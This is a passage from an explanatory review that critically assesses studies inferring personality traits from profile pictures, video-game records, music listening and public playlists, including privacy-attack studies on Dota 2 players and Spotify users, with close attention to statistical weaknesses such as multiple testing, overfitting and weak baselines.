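Colour may also be the wrong thing to measure. *Cross-platform and cross-interaction study of user personality* (Samani, Guntuku and colleagues, 2018) studied 300 users of the photo site Flickr who had taken a questionnaire. It found that features describing the content of the pictures they posted and liked predicted their traits better than colours did. However, five of the 17 earlier studies it lists also used 300 Flickr users, apparently the same people, so research on images depends on this one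 sample much as research on Likes depends on myPersonality.

### Profile pictures: 66,502 tweeters and 11,736 Facebook users

Two larger studies used a single profile picture per person and got their trait scores in different ways.

| | Liu and colleagues | Segalin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Platform | Twitter | Facebook |
| People | 66,502 | 11,736 |
| Source of trait scores | a model's estimate from each person's tweets | a questionnaire |
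| Image features | 85 | 5,418 |
| Accuracy | r from 0.15 to 0.19 | 55% to 56% of people on the right side of the mean |

The Twitter scores are the weaker measure of personality. Liu and colleagues estimated them from up to 3,200 tweets per person, using the word model that Schwartz, Park and colleagues had trained on Facebook posts. Among the 254 people who had also taken a questionnaire, the estimates' correlations with self-reports ranged from 0.15 for agreeableness to 0.22 for conscientiousness, about half of what the model had reached on Facebook.

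A picture model trained on personality scores inferred from tweets learns which pictures go with a way of writing. Smiling correlated 0.19 with conscientiousness and 0.15 with agreeableness, but only 0.05 with extraversion, where one would expect the strongest link. Park and colleagues suspected that their word model relies on the same cheerful words for conscientiousness and agreeableness, so smiling may go with cheerful tweets and be a poor sign of whether someone is organised. *Deep Inference of Personality Traits by Integrating Image and Word Use* (2018) measured personality even less directly. It used no questionnaire, but gathered public Instagram photos by tag and treated each tag as a sign of a high or low level of one trait.

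Liu and colleagues repeated their analysis on a smaller group of 429 people who had answered a questionnaire and had a usable picture. Predictions from all 85 features correlated 0.19 with openness, 0.15 with neuroticism, 0.13 with conscientiousness, 0.10 with extraversion and 0.05 with agreeableness. The average correlation of 0.12 would rank 54% of pairs of people correctly. They also ran 260 tests on single features. Three were significant at the 1% level, about as many as the two or three expected by chance.

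Segalin and colleagues had the better personality scores, because their Facebook users came from myPersonality and had taken its questionnaire. Their method placed 55% to 56% of people on the correct side of the mean, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.16 to 0.19 if the usual normal distributions hold. When they dropped the middle half of people and compared only the top and bottom quarters, accuracy rose to between 60% and 62%, or a correlation of about 0.20 to 0.24. An earlier study of 100 Facebook profile pictures had reported nearly 65% without dropping anybody, which illustrates how small samples can make a method look more accurate than it is.

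Segalin and colleagues got their best accuracy from neural network features, which told the top quarter of people on a trait from the bottom quarter 59% to 61% of the time. The 82 readable features, such as colours and faces, managed 52% to 55%. Even these modest figures may be too high. Before training, the researchers kept only the features that correlated significantly with a trait. They call this a preliminary step, which suggests that they used everybody, including the people later held out for testing. About 205 of the 4,096 network features would pass a 5% test by chance, and the paper reports keeping 248 for extraversion in one place and 284 in another, so most of them could be accidents of this sample. The paper mentions a correction for multiple tests, but the network features it counts as significant have an average correlation of 0.012, and with 11,736 people even an uncorrected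 5% test requires about 0.018.

The two studies do agree on faces. On both platforms, extraverted, conscientious and agreeable people had more faces in their profile pictures, and open people had fewer. The correlations range from 0.03 to 0.11 in absolute value. One study took its personality scores from tweets and the other from a questionnaire, so the scoring method can't easily explain the match. The studies conflict again on colour. Neurotic users had less colourful pictures on Twitter and slightly more colourful ones on Facebook, though the two teams calculated colourfulness differently.

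The image software in these studies is old. Segalin and colleagues used a network built for a 2012 competition, and Samani and colleagues used the one that did best in the 2014 edition. Current language models can read images and could rate a photo zero-shot, as GPT-4 rated Facebook posts. They would recognise a wedding or a joke, whereas the older networks found objects, so the figures above may understate how much can now be inferred from a picture.

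### Posing, filters and the people looking

People choose their pictures, and the choice can reveal or hide their personality. Liu and colleagues found both effects in profile pictures. Neuroticism correlated 0.08 with a face showing no expression and −0.11 with joy, but only 0.06 with anger and 0.03 with sadness. They point to the social norm against looking sad or angry in a profile picture, which neurotic people seem to follow while still smiling less. Conscientious people tended to post what others expect, a single smiling face, while open people often posted something other than a face.

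Filters are harder to interpret because each one changes every colour feature at once. Someone might pick a filter for its effect on the mood of a photo, which could reflect a trait fairly steadily. They might also pick it because friends use it, but that choice would change with fashion, so a model trained in one year would be less accurate on pictures from another.

Segalin and colleagues also compared people with software at judging personality from pictures. They had 23 people rate 150 profile pictures, all from the top and bottom quarters, for extraversion and neuroticism. The raters were right 60% of the time for extraversion and 58% for neuroticism, compared with 68% and 69% for the model. But the same approach scored only 62% and 60% on the full set of top and bottom quarters. With 150 pictures, the 95% interval around 68% runs from about 60% to 75%, so much of the model's lead could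 come from an easy sample. The human figures are averages of single raters, who agreed only weakly. Pooling their 23 ratings for each picture would probably have made them more accurate.

Strangers judge personality better from a whole account. *Insta personality* (2023) averaged the judgments of observers who looked at the Instagram accounts of people they had never met. These averages correlated 0.44 with extraversion and 0.25 with conscientiousness, the highest and lowest correlations among the Big Five. The users' personality scores combined their own answers with ratings by acquaintances, which is more reliable than using a questionnaire alone. An Instagram account therefore seems to contain much more information about its owner than the colour statistics have captured.

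Some of the information in pictures, though, is about the impression their owner makes on others. Segalin and colleagues describe an earlier experiment on the 300 Flickr users, who had each marked 200 pictures as favourites. A neural network classified the users' own questionnaire scores correctly 54% of the time, barely better than a coin toss, but it classified the ratings that 12 outside assessors had given the same users correctly 65% of the time.

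## Play in video games: World of Warcraft, Battlefield 3 and games built as tests

Unlike photo accounts, which hold what people decide to show, game records hold what players did, down to how often a character fell off a cliff. *World of Warcraft* is an online fantasy game in which people create characters who explore, fight and craft goods. Its publisher posted detailed records of each character on a public website, Battle.net. *Introverted elves & conscientious gnomes* (Yee, Ducheneaut and colleagues, 2011) paired four months of these records with questionnaires from 1,040 players.

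### Matching players to their characters

Ducheneaut and Yee (2012) describe the method in full in *Les jeux vidéo en ligne, un miroir de la personnalité des internautes ?* They recruited adults through gaming forums, advertisements, Twitter and old mailing lists. Each player answered 20 personality questions and listed up to six active characters. A program then looked up every character on Battle.net once a day and saved its profile.

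The researchers reduced the roughly 3,500 variables in a profile to 46 measures. Many of these are shares rather than totals, because people who play more have higher totals on nearly everything. A player's exploration score, for example, is the achievement points earned by travelling divided by all achievement points.

The table shows correlations between eight of the measures and the five traits.

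| Measure | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Emotional stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of achievements from dungeons (group play) | −0.17 | −0.12 | 0.12 | −0.17 | 0.01 |
| Share from quests (often solitary) | −0.01 | 0.02 | −0.10 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| Share from exploration | 0.13 | 0.06 | −0.04 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| Share from crafting and other professions | 0.12 | 0.07 | −0.04 | 0.13 | −0.02 |
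| Share from fighting other players | −0.01 | −0.03 | 0.00 | −0.12 | 0.07 |
| Hugs given to other characters | 0.09 | 0.10 | −0.02 | 0.11 | −0.03 |
| Share of loot rolls claiming "need" | −0.09 | −0.08 | 0.10 | −0.14 | −0.06 |
| Deaths from falling | 0.00 | −0.07 | 0.02 | −0.05 | −0.02 |

Most of the links between personality and play make sense. Extraverts favoured dungeons, which require a team, and introverts favoured quests. Disagreeable players fought other players more. They also claimed more often to "need" an item, which gives a player priority when a group rolls dice for loot. Emotional stability had few links to play. According to the article's text, less stable players prefer fighting other players, but its table shows a weak correlation in the opposite direction.

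The largest of the 230 correlations was 0.17, which accounts for 3% of the variance and would rank 55% of pairs of players correctly. To check whether the results as a whole could be due to chance, Ducheneaut and Yee randomly reassigned the data among players 1,000 times and counted how many correlations were significant at the 5% level each time. The average was 11.5, compared with 83 in the real data.

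They also fitted a regression for each trait using its ten strongest measures. The multiple correlation, R, ranged from 0.20 for conscientiousness to 0.30 for extraversion and agreeableness. These figures overstate how well the models would predict new people's traits, because the researchers did not use cross-validation. The test statistics for extraversion imply that its model included only about 490 players, perhaps because the others lacked some of the measures. Shen, Brdiczka and colleagues later added text and social ties to the play records in *Inferring Personality of Online Gamers by Fusing Multiple-View Predictions*, but they used the same 1,040 players, so their work doesn't show whether the links hold in a new sample.

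### A larger sample and weaker links

*Battlefield 3* is an online shooter in which teams of soldiers fight each other. For *PsyOps* (2013), Tekofsky, Spronck and colleagues recruited 13,376 of its players through a promotional website. Each answered 100 personality questions and let the researchers download their game statistics from a public database. They turned 826 statistics into 173 measures of play style and analysed data from 6,373 of the players.

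Of the 865 correlations between these measures and the five traits, 311 were significant at the 5% level, compared with about 43 expected by chance. Only four were larger than 0.1. In the *World of Warcraft* study, 24 of 230 correlations were that large, even though players answered a questionnaire one fifth as long. Tekofsky and colleagues nevertheless concluded that play style is significantly related to personality.

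Age could explain much of the relationship, because older players in the sample were slower and more conscientious. The rate at which players earned points for unlocking new equipment had the most and strongest links to personality of any play measure. In later work on the same data, this rate correlated −0.42 with age. Age correlated 0.20 with conscientiousness. Age alone would therefore produce a correlation of about −0.08 (−0.42 × 0.20) between conscientiousness and the unlocking rate, even if conscientious people played no differently from others of the same age. Most of the correlations in the study were no stronger than that.

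### How many variables and few players produce false findings

Smaller studies reported much stronger links. In these studies, researchers brought students or other volunteers into a laboratory, had them play for up to an hour and logged nearly every move and line of dialogue.

In *Player Profiling with Fallout 3*, Spronck, Balemans and van Lankveld (2012) had 36 students play the opening of a commercial role-playing game. They logged 165 variables, such as how often a player chose a particular reply, and added 27 totals. The 192 variables and five traits gave 960 correlations to test.

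Spronck and colleagues found 101 significant correlations in 960 tests, but about 96 would be expected by chance even if personality had no effect on how these students played. With only 36 people, two unrelated quantities will often correlate at 0.2 or more by accident. The researchers used one-tailed tests, which have a 5% chance of a false positive in one direction and are suitable when the researcher has predicted that direction beforehand. They counted both positive and negative correlations, which raised the chance of a false positive to 10%.

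The simplest remedy is the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 960 tests, a level of 0.05 becomes about 0.00005. A correlation among 36 players then needs to reach about 0.62 to pass, instead of 0.28. Spronck and colleagues say that theirs seldom reached 0.5, so few if any would pass. The correction would also reject real but modest correlations. A correlation of 0.17, the largest in *World of Warcraft*, would need about 560 players to pass.

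The problem is even clearer in the same paper's regressions. The model for neuroticism used 23 variables and reproduced all 36 scores exactly (R² = 1.000). With 36 people, even 23 columns of random numbers would give an average R² of 0.66, and the researchers' procedure picked the most useful 23 variables from 192. They concede that the correlations are probably overfitted but still conclude that game observations can yield a valid personality profile.

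*Games as Personality Profiling Tools* (2011), an earlier study by the same group (van Lankveld, Spronck and colleagues), used a module they had built for the role-playing game *Neverwinter Nights*. In data from 44 players, it found 189 significant correlations between 275 variables and five personality traits. Some were as small as 0.25, which would pass only a one-tailed test, so chance would produce about 137. Openness accounted for 101 of the 189, and the other four traits together had 88, fewer than the 110 expected by chance.

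The result for openness may be real, but its 101 findings are closer to one, because more open players spent less time in the game and most of the variables were raw counts of places entered and replies chosen. A player who finishes early has lower counts on many of these variables at once. Dividing by playing time, as Ducheneaut and Yee did for some of their measures, would have shown whether openness was related to anything besides playing time.

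The large studies hold up better under the same correction. About 19 of the 83 significant correlations in *World of Warcraft* would survive it, assuming every player had every measure. In *You are who you play you are*, Tekofsky (2017) applied the correction to 5,426 of the original *Battlefield 3* players. Of 850 trait correlations, 58 survived, none above 0.2, and Tekofsky concluded this time that personality and play style are unrelated.

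The 58 correlations that passed the corrected test are very unlikely to be accidents, because chance alone would produce even one in only about one such study in twenty. But they are very weak. With this many players, a correlation of 0.055 passes even the corrected test, and any of the links could still reflect age.

The thesis also reports that no correlation with an individual questionnaire statement passed its test. In 2013 the researchers had found 17 such correlations above 0.1, which should have passed easily. The thesis excluded another 930 players whose ratios were infinite, such as people who had never lost a match, and these players may have produced the larger correlations in 2013.

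### What players choose and what the rules decide

Players can show a preference only where a game's rules leave them a choice. *World of Warcraft* players choose how much time to spend fighting each other, and less agreeable people spent more. In *Battlefield 3*, everyone shoots at other players. Much of what remains to measure, such as kills per minute, depends on reflexes and practice, which may be why play statistics were much more strongly related to age than to personality.

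Rules also shape the choices players do have. The best equipment in *World of Warcraft* comes from dungeons that a player can't complete alone, so even people who dislike company join groups to get it. The dungeon share therefore reflects ambition as well as sociability, and it correlated more strongly with low agreeableness than with extraversion. In *Fallout 3*, every player has to pass through certain places to advance the story, and in some conversations most of the available replies are refusals or sarcastic remarks, so a friendly player may pick a rude one for lack of a better option.

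World of Warcraft players have a lot of freedom over their character's appearance and name. Yet in *Personality Impressions of World of Warcraft Players Based on Their Avatars and Usernames*, observers who judged players' personalities from these agreed with one another but were not accurate.

Findings from one game often do not hold in another. Open players explored more in *World of Warcraft* and *Fallout 3*, but in *Neverwinter Nights* they moved around less and hurried to the end. Spronck and colleagues interpret the results from *Fallout 3* and *Neverwinter Nights* as fast exploration, and found that neurotic players took longer to finish both games. Agreeableness had the most links to behaviour in *World of Warcraft*, but in the war game *Clash of Kings*, Gao and colleagues found that neither agreeableness nor openness significantly predicted what players did. They also found that extraverts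 were more aggressive.

None of these studies trained a model on one game and tested it on another. Often that would be impossible, since *Battlefield 3* has no fishing and *World of Warcraft* has no tanks to drive. Even one game's records can change during a study. The *Battlefield 3* database changed format during data collection, which left only the first 9,366 of the 13,376 submissions usable.

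### Public match statistics as a privacy attack

In an *attribute inference attack*, someone uses public data to work out private facts about a person. Tricomi, Facciolo and colleagues (2022), in *Attribute Inference Attacks in Online Multiplayer Video Games*, tried this on players of *Dota 2*, a game where two teams of five try to destroy each other's base. Tracking websites publish match records for tens of millions of its players, who use them to study their own and others' play. *From Beats to Breaches* describes public playlists as exposing people in a similar way.

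The attacker surveys some players to learn their traits, downloads their match records, trains a model and then applies it to anyone whose player name is known. Tricomi and colleagues simulated this attack with 484 volunteers and 26,241 matches. They used a ten-question test to sort each volunteer into a low, medium or high group on each trait. The table compares the model's accuracy after 30 matches with the accuracy of assigning everyone to the same group, calculated from the group sizes in the whole sample.

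| Trait | Model's top guess | Always the largest group | Either of the model's top two guesses | Always the two largest groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 51% | 56% | 78% | 81% |
| Conscientiousness | 53% | 39% | 80% | 76% |
| Extraversion | 54% | 47% | 82% | 79% |
| Agreeableness | 51% | 60% | 77% | 81% |
| Neuroticism | 56% | 54% | 81% | 81% |

The model did worse than always giving the same answer on openness and agreeableness, and clearly better only on conscientiousness and extraversion. This comparison slightly disadvantages the model, because the researchers tuned it to treat the three groups equally. On a score that weights the groups equally, it reached 44 to 47 out of 100 from a single match, against 33 or 34 for random guessing, so the records contain some information about personality. That information came from features that required knowledge of the game, such as players'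 slang in chat. Without them, the model did no better than guessing.

A model trained only to find introverts looks much stronger. It was right about 76% of the people it flagged and found 73% of all introverts. If the usual normal distributions hold, that corresponds to a correlation of about 0.7 with a ten-question test, which is hard to believe given the 54% in the table. The test group was probably small, about 100 people if the researchers split the sample as they did in their other experiments.

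The precision of up to 98% reported in the abstract is for identifying players aged 13 to 18, not for predicting personality. The model found only about half of these players, perhaps six in each test group. Although that is a small number, the finding fits the strong age effects in *Battlefield 3*. An attacker looking for children also doesn't need to find them all.

Players could hide their matches, but then others could not learn from them, and an attacker might still recover the statistics from teammates' records. Eisele and Apruzzese (2024) extended the work to other gaming communities in *Hey Players, there is a problem…*. The researchers told survey respondents in a PC Gamer forum post, *survey results privacy in video games*, that the main aim had been to test their exposure to such attacks, not to learn about their gaming preferences. A real attacker could collect training data in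 the same way.

### Games built for hiring

A game designed as a test can put every player in the same situations and let them make the choices it is meant to measure. People play it to be assessed, so the inference is not passive, but they may not know which behaviour is scored. Supporters hope this makes results harder to fake than on a questionnaire.

Elyasi, VarastehNezhad and Taghiyareh (2026), in *MentalGame*, list 26 studies of game-based assessment from 2019 to 2023. Of the 22 studies whose type of game is known, 19 used games built for the study. Some turned questionnaire items directly into story choices, and one role-playing game had only 12 decision points. Such games are close to illustrated questionnaires, while others try to infer traits from how people play.

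In January 2026, Elyasi and colleagues reported on a phone game meant to identify people suited to software development. It has short stages of puzzles, memory tasks and survival under time pressure, and it logs pauses, retries, surrenders and optional challenges. The researchers report 94% accuracy and 97% precision, but only 39 of the 132 people they analysed had a verified label, based on background and expert judgment. A model labelled the other 93 from their Myers-Briggs results and self-ratings. That model was 80% accurate, so perhaps 19 of the 93 labels are wrong.

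The 94% accuracy therefore mostly measures agreement with labels inferred from a questionnaire. The test group was also small. The best model's accuracy, precision and recall are all consistent with a group of 33 people, 27 of them labelled "suitable". The model labelled 31 correctly, compared with 27 if it had labelled everyone suitable. It also relied on a method that uses the labels to compress about 120 game variables. The paper doesn't make clear whether the researchers excluded the test group when fitting this step. If they included it, the result is too high.

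People labelled suitable won more puzzles and gave up less often. Elyasi and colleagues acknowledge that this could reflect reasoning ability or practice with similar games as much as personality. They present the game as career guidance and a possible aid to early screening, though employers would face legal limits on using it to screen applicants. They did not follow anyone into a job, so the study can't show whether the game predicts who will be a good developer. It also can't show that the game is less biased than a questionnaire, because most of the answers the game learned from came from one.

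## Music listening and playlists: from rated excerpts to Spotify histories

Streaming users can play almost any song at any time, while a game's rules limit what players can do. This freedom makes music choices a promising source of evidence about personality. Before streaming existed, psychologists studied the link by asking people which kinds of music they liked.

In *The do re mi's of everyday life*, Rentfrow and Gosling (2003) carried out six studies and found that the musical tastes of more than 3,500 people fell into four broad dimensions. The University of Texas at Austin's *University researchers find clues to personality traits in musical preferences* (2003) lists them as reflective and complex, intense and rebellious, upbeat and conventional, and energetic and rhythmic. People who wanted creative and intellectual stimulation preferred complex, unconventional styles, and sociable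 people preferred lively ones.

Later studies found weaker links. Schäfer and Mehlhorn (2017), in *Can personality traits predict musical style preferences?*, pooled the results of nearly 30 studies. Only six of the 30 pooled correlations reached 0.10, according to Larissa Sust's doctoral thesis, *Smartphone Sensing for the Ecologically Valid Assessment of Individual Differences in Music-Listening Behavior* (2024). The largest, 0.21, was between openness and complex music.

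Asking people which genres they like has its own problems. Researchers don't agree on which genres to list, "rock" means different things to different people, and students may claim to like whatever their friends like. One way round these problems is to play people music and ask how much they like it.

### Fifteen seconds of unfamiliar music

In *Musical Preferences Predict Personality*, Nave, Minxha and colleagues (2018) had myPersonality users rate 25 excerpts, each 15 seconds long. The main set came from a stock library, so few people would have heard the music before, and the artists were not named. Five excerpts represented each of five styles: mellow, unpretentious (country and folk), sophisticated (classical and jazz), intense (punk and heavy metal) and contemporary (rap and electronic dance music).

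The researchers predicted each trait from the 25 ratings with a cross-validated LASSO regression. Among 17,904 people, the predictions correlated with self-reports at 0.25 for openness, 0.16 for extraversion, 0.15 for agreeableness, 0.12 for neuroticism and 0.11 for conscientiousness. With a correlation of 0.25, the model would pick the more open of two people 58% of the time.

Open people liked the sophisticated excerpts more (0.16) and the mellow and contemporary ones less (−0.12 and −0.11). Extraverts liked the unpretentious ones more (0.13). These figures are adjusted for age, gender and how much each person liked the excerpts in general. Agreeable people liked all the excerpts a little more (0.14) but didn't favor any particular style. They may enjoy music more, or they may give higher ratings on surveys in general.

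Surveys made up entirely of rock excerpts also predicted all five traits better than chance, so the ratings reflect more than which genre someone identifies with.

### How much age and gender already explain

In a second study, Nave and colleagues analyzed Facebook Likes for musicians from 21,929 myPersonality users who had each liked at least 20 artists. They used SVD to reduce the 62,036 artists to 500 components. Unlike in the 2013 study of Likes, they ran the SVD on the training groups only.

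They also predicted each trait from age and gender alone, then from age, gender and music together. This makes it possible to check how far the music and the demographic information overlap. If two sets of predictions are unrelated to each other, a model that uses both should reach a correlation of about

combined r = √(r₁² + r₂²)

where r₁ and r₂ are the correlations that each reaches alone. A combined result below this value means that the two partly repeat each other. The last column of the table gives the value from this formula. The rows for excerpts cover the roughly 8,100 people who gave their age and gender, so some figures differ slightly from those above.

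| Music data | Trait | Age and gender | Music | All together | Expected without overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excerpts | Openness | 0.03 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Excerpts | Conscientiousness | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Excerpts | Extraversion | −0.01 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Excerpts | Agreeableness | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Excerpts | Neuroticism | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Likes | Openness | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
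| Likes | Conscientiousness | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| Likes | Extraversion | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Likes | Agreeableness | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Likes | Neuroticism | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.25 |

For the excerpts, the combined results match the formula for every trait. Ratings of unfamiliar music therefore seem to provide some information about personality beyond age and gender, although very little for neuroticism and conscientiousness.

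Likes for musicians predict neuroticism with a correlation of 0.18, compared with 0.12 for excerpts, but age and gender alone reach 0.17, and adding Likes to them does not improve the prediction. Likes probably predicted neuroticism because the artists people liked reflected their age and gender. Conscientiousness shows the same overlap to a lesser degree. Differences of 0.01 or 0.02 between models mean little, because Nave and colleagues drew new random groups for each model.

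Age could not predict personality well in these data because most users were close to the median age of 21 or 22. In a sample that runs from teenagers to pensioners, age would predict traits such as conscientiousness better, and a model that infers age from music would therefore appear better at predicting personality.

### Three months of Spotify

Likes show which artists people want to be associated with, not necessarily which ones they play. *Just the Way You Are* (Anderson, Gil and colleagues, 2021) used the listening histories of 5,808 Spotify users over three months. They streamed 17.6 million songs for more than 662,000 hours, or about 3,000 songs and 114 hours each, which is an hour and a quarter a day. The average play lasted two and a quarter minutes, which suggests that people skipped many songs partway through.

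The researchers described each user with 211 measures of mood, genre, demographics and listening behaviour. The behavioural measures included the device people used and the number of artists they followed. Correlations between predicted and self-reported traits ranged from 0.26 for agreeableness to 0.37 for emotional stability. Conscientiousness had the second-highest correlation and openness only the third-highest.

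Anderson and colleagues present these results as a challenge to Schäfer and Mehlhorn, and argue that personality matters more for musical taste than questionnaires had suggested. They had a stake in this conclusion. Spotify's advertising site quotes two of them, Gibson and Wolf, on measures of how varied a user's listening is and how much new music they discover. Gibson hopes such measures can show whether someone is introverted, or likes cats or horror films.

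The order of the traits is odd, because nearly every other study of music finds openness the easiest to predict and emotional stability among the hardest. Sust's explanation is that age and gender were among the 211 inputs. They were among the most useful predictors for every trait except openness, and the two best results, for emotional stability and conscientiousness, relied heavily on age. Age and gender also predicted these two traits best among Nave and colleagues' volunteers.

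How much listening contributes to the 0.37 correlation depends on how well age and gender predict the trait on their own. If they predicted it with a correlation of 0.17, as they did for neuroticism among Facebook users, and did not overlap with the listening data, listening alone would account for a correlation of 0.33 (√(0.37² − 0.17²)). If the Spotify users varied more in age and the correlation from age and gender were 0.30, listening would account for only 0.22. This uncertainty matters less for openness, because its prediction relied mostly on music.

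### Melody and lyrics on 330 phones

Sust and colleagues left age and gender out. Their 2023 study, reprinted in the thesis, used logs from an Android research app that recorded the title and artist of each song people played over 3 to 85 days. The participants were mostly German students, and their average age was 22. They also answered a 300-item questionnaire.

For each song, the researchers collected audio measures from Spotify, such as tempo, loudness, *energy* (how fast, loud and noisy a song feels) and *valence* (how cheerful it sounds). They also collected the words from a lyrics website and turned them into emotion scores, 30 topics and a 768-number embedding. They then averaged each measure over everything a person had played and added a few measures of listening habits, for a total of 844 features.

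Averaging loses information, because someone who alternates between lullabies with an energy of 0.1 and metal with an energy of 0.9 gets the same score as someone who only plays songs at 0.5. The lookups also missed many songs. On average, Spotify's measures covered 57% of the tracks a person played, and the lyrics covered 42%.

Random forests predicted openness with a cross-validated correlation of 0.25. The correlations were 0.13 for conscientiousness, 0.07 for extraversion, 0.04 for agreeableness and −0.06 for emotional stability. With 330 people, the 95% interval around 0.25 runs from about 0.15 to 0.35, so the openness result is consistent with the results from both the excerpts and the Likes. The other four are harder to interpret, because a model trained on about 300 people can easily miss weak patterns that one trained on 16,000 would find.

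Three of 35 traits and facets passed the significance test: openness, openness to imagination and openness to feelings. The researchers corrected each test for comparing two kinds of model, but not for testing 35 outcomes, and one or two of those would pass by chance. But all three belong to the trait that earlier studies had singled out, so the results are probably not due to chance.

The table shows how well the melodies and the lyrics did separately.

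| Trait or facet | Audio measures only | Lyrics only |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| Openness to aesthetics | 0.26 | 0.19 |
| Openness to feelings | 0.29 | 0.21 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.07 | 0.12 |
| Ambition (conscientiousness) | −0.03 | 0.15 |
| Friendliness (extraversion) | 0.16 | 0.13 |

People high in openness to feelings played quieter, more acoustic and less energetic songs, with correlations of 0.23 to 0.27 in absolute value. Both sources help predict openness, but only lyrics seem to help predict conscientiousness. The differences between the columns are small for a sample of this size, and the researchers did not test them for significance.

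The findings on interpretable lyric features look less secure. People who played more love songs scored higher on conscientiousness (0.15), which Sust finds hard to reconcile with a trait about planning and following rules. The link could plausibly be due to chance, since there were 844 features to search and the conscientiousness model was not significant. Sust also could not tell whether the German participants had fully understood the lyrics, which were mainly in English.

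Another limit is that some people can't be scored at all. The researchers dropped more than half of their 684 participants for having played fewer than five different songs with lyrics that could be found. Even for the rest, music may be a minor source of information, since it added almost nothing when researchers combined it with the other records on people's phones.

In a second study for the thesis, Sust tested whether traits also explain what people play at a given moment. Over 14 days, 110 people reported their mood several times while an app logged their music. The data supported none of the preregistered hypotheses about personality, such as that extraverts would choose more cheerful songs. The only significant effect was that people who felt more energised played more energetic music. The sample was small, so weak effects of personality could have gone undetected, but the result agrees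 with the general finding that traits predict average behaviour better than single choices.

### What public playlists give away

Listening histories are private, but many Spotify users make their playlists public. In *All of Me*, Tricomi, Pajola and colleagues (2024) surveyed 739 users, recruited mainly through Reddit, Facebook and Telegram, and downloaded their 10,286 public playlists. They used a ten-question test to sort people into low, medium and high groups on each trait, as in the simulated attack on *Dota 2* players, which Tricomi also worked on.

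In *From Beats to Breaches*, Cecconello, Conti and colleagues (2026) applied newer models to the same data, trying to infer 15 attributes: age, gender, country, relationship status, employment, economic status, drinking, smoking, sport, whether the user paid for Spotify, and the Big Five personality traits. Some of the models treat a user's playlists as a set, and others link any two playlists that share a song.

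Both teams report F1 scores, weighted by group size in 2024 and equally across groups in 2026. On the 2026 measure, random guessing among three groups scores about 0.33. The table compares the best model for each trait with guessing. The 2024 guessing scores are calculated from the group sizes.

| Trait | Best model, 2024 | Guessing, 2024 | Best model, 2026 | Guessing, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
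| Openness | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.33 |
| Extraversion | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.33 |
| Agreeableness | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| Neuroticism | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.44 | 0.33 |

These gains are much smaller than the papers suggest, because both use weak baselines. The 2024 paper reports that random guessing scores 0.31 for openness and 0.24 for neuroticism. Putting everyone in the largest group would score about the same, and guessing in proportion to the group sizes would score higher. The 2026 paper's baseline is even weaker, at 0.04 for openness, the score a model gets by labeling every user "low" when only 7% of them are.

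Playlists carry some information about conscientiousness, extraversion and neuroticism, but hardly any about agreeableness. The poor result for openness contradicts every other study, probably because only about 52 of the 739 users scored low on openness, too few for a model to learn what their playlists have in common. Each figure comes from the best of several models, so it is probably a little too high. The model that did best on neuroticism scored 0.25 on openness, worse than guessing.

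Among other attributes, the best 2026 scores were 0.59 for drinking and 0.61 for smoking, where guessing scores 0.50, and 0.35 for sport, where guessing scores 0.33. Gender was much easier to predict. In the 2024 study, the best model scored 0.71, compared with 0.54 for guessing.

Cecconello and colleagues also tested a defence that adds decoy playlists to a user's account. A single decoy lowered the scores by about 10% on average. They chose the decoys knowing exactly which model the attacker used, so a user without that knowledge could expect less protection.

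### Does taste express personality or background?

One explanation for these findings is that people choose music that suits them. Nave and colleagues suggest that people may pick music that confirms and advertises who they think they are, keeps them in a particular mood, or goes with activities they like, such as dancing. Vuoskoski (2017), in *Musical Preference*, argues instead that people's taste is largely shaped by their social surroundings. If age, class or friends influence both taste and personality, music could predict traits even if personality did not influence taste.

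Gender and age are the easiest part of this to check. Sust and colleagues left them out of their model, but that does not rule out their influence, because the model can recover them from the music. Nave and colleagues used a better test, adding them to a model that already included music. By that test, age and gender do not explain the links between music and openness or extraversion, since they barely predict either trait, but they do explain much of the apparent link with neuroticism.

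Extraversion has weaker support elsewhere, with pooled correlations near zero in the questionnaire studies and a correlation of 0.07 in the phone data. So openness is the only trait that music predicts in almost every kind of data.

Class is harder to rule out. The best 2024 playlist model scored 0.40 for self-reported economic status, against 0.39 for guessing, so playlists can't be revealing personality mainly through income. But class also includes schooling and upbringing, which may matter more than income for whether someone grows up with jazz or opera. Open people are more drawn to the arts in general, so it is hard to tell whether such an upbringing produces openness, a taste for this music, or both.

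*The universal link between personality and musical preferences*, Dabrowska's article in the Cambridge student newspaper Varsity, describes a study that found the same links between traits and musical tastes around the world. Among Nave and colleagues' volunteers, ratings of the excerpts also improved on predictions of personality from age and gender for people living outside the United States, Britain and Canada. These findings count against local culture as the whole explanation for the links. However, the excerpts were all Western, and jazz may be seen as clever music in many countries.

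Peer influence remains the least tested explanation. Having people rate unnamed excerpts removes the effect of an artist's fame, but not the effect of years of hearing similar music with friends. To test for peer influence, researchers would need to know what participants' friends listen to, then check whether a person's own taste still predicts their openness after controlling for their friends' taste. None of these studies collected that information.

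## Smartphone logs and sensors: the PhoneStudy project

Besides the songs its owner plays, a phone can record much of what they do each day. An app with the right permissions can log every call and text, every other app the owner opens, the phone's location and the time the screen first lights up in the morning. People do most of these things without an audience in mind, and the data exist even for those who never use social media. PhoneStudy, a project at Ludwig Maximilian University of Munich (LMU), is the best-known attempt to infer personality from such data. Its researchers designed their analysis to address the weaknesses of earlier phone studies.

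### The first attempts

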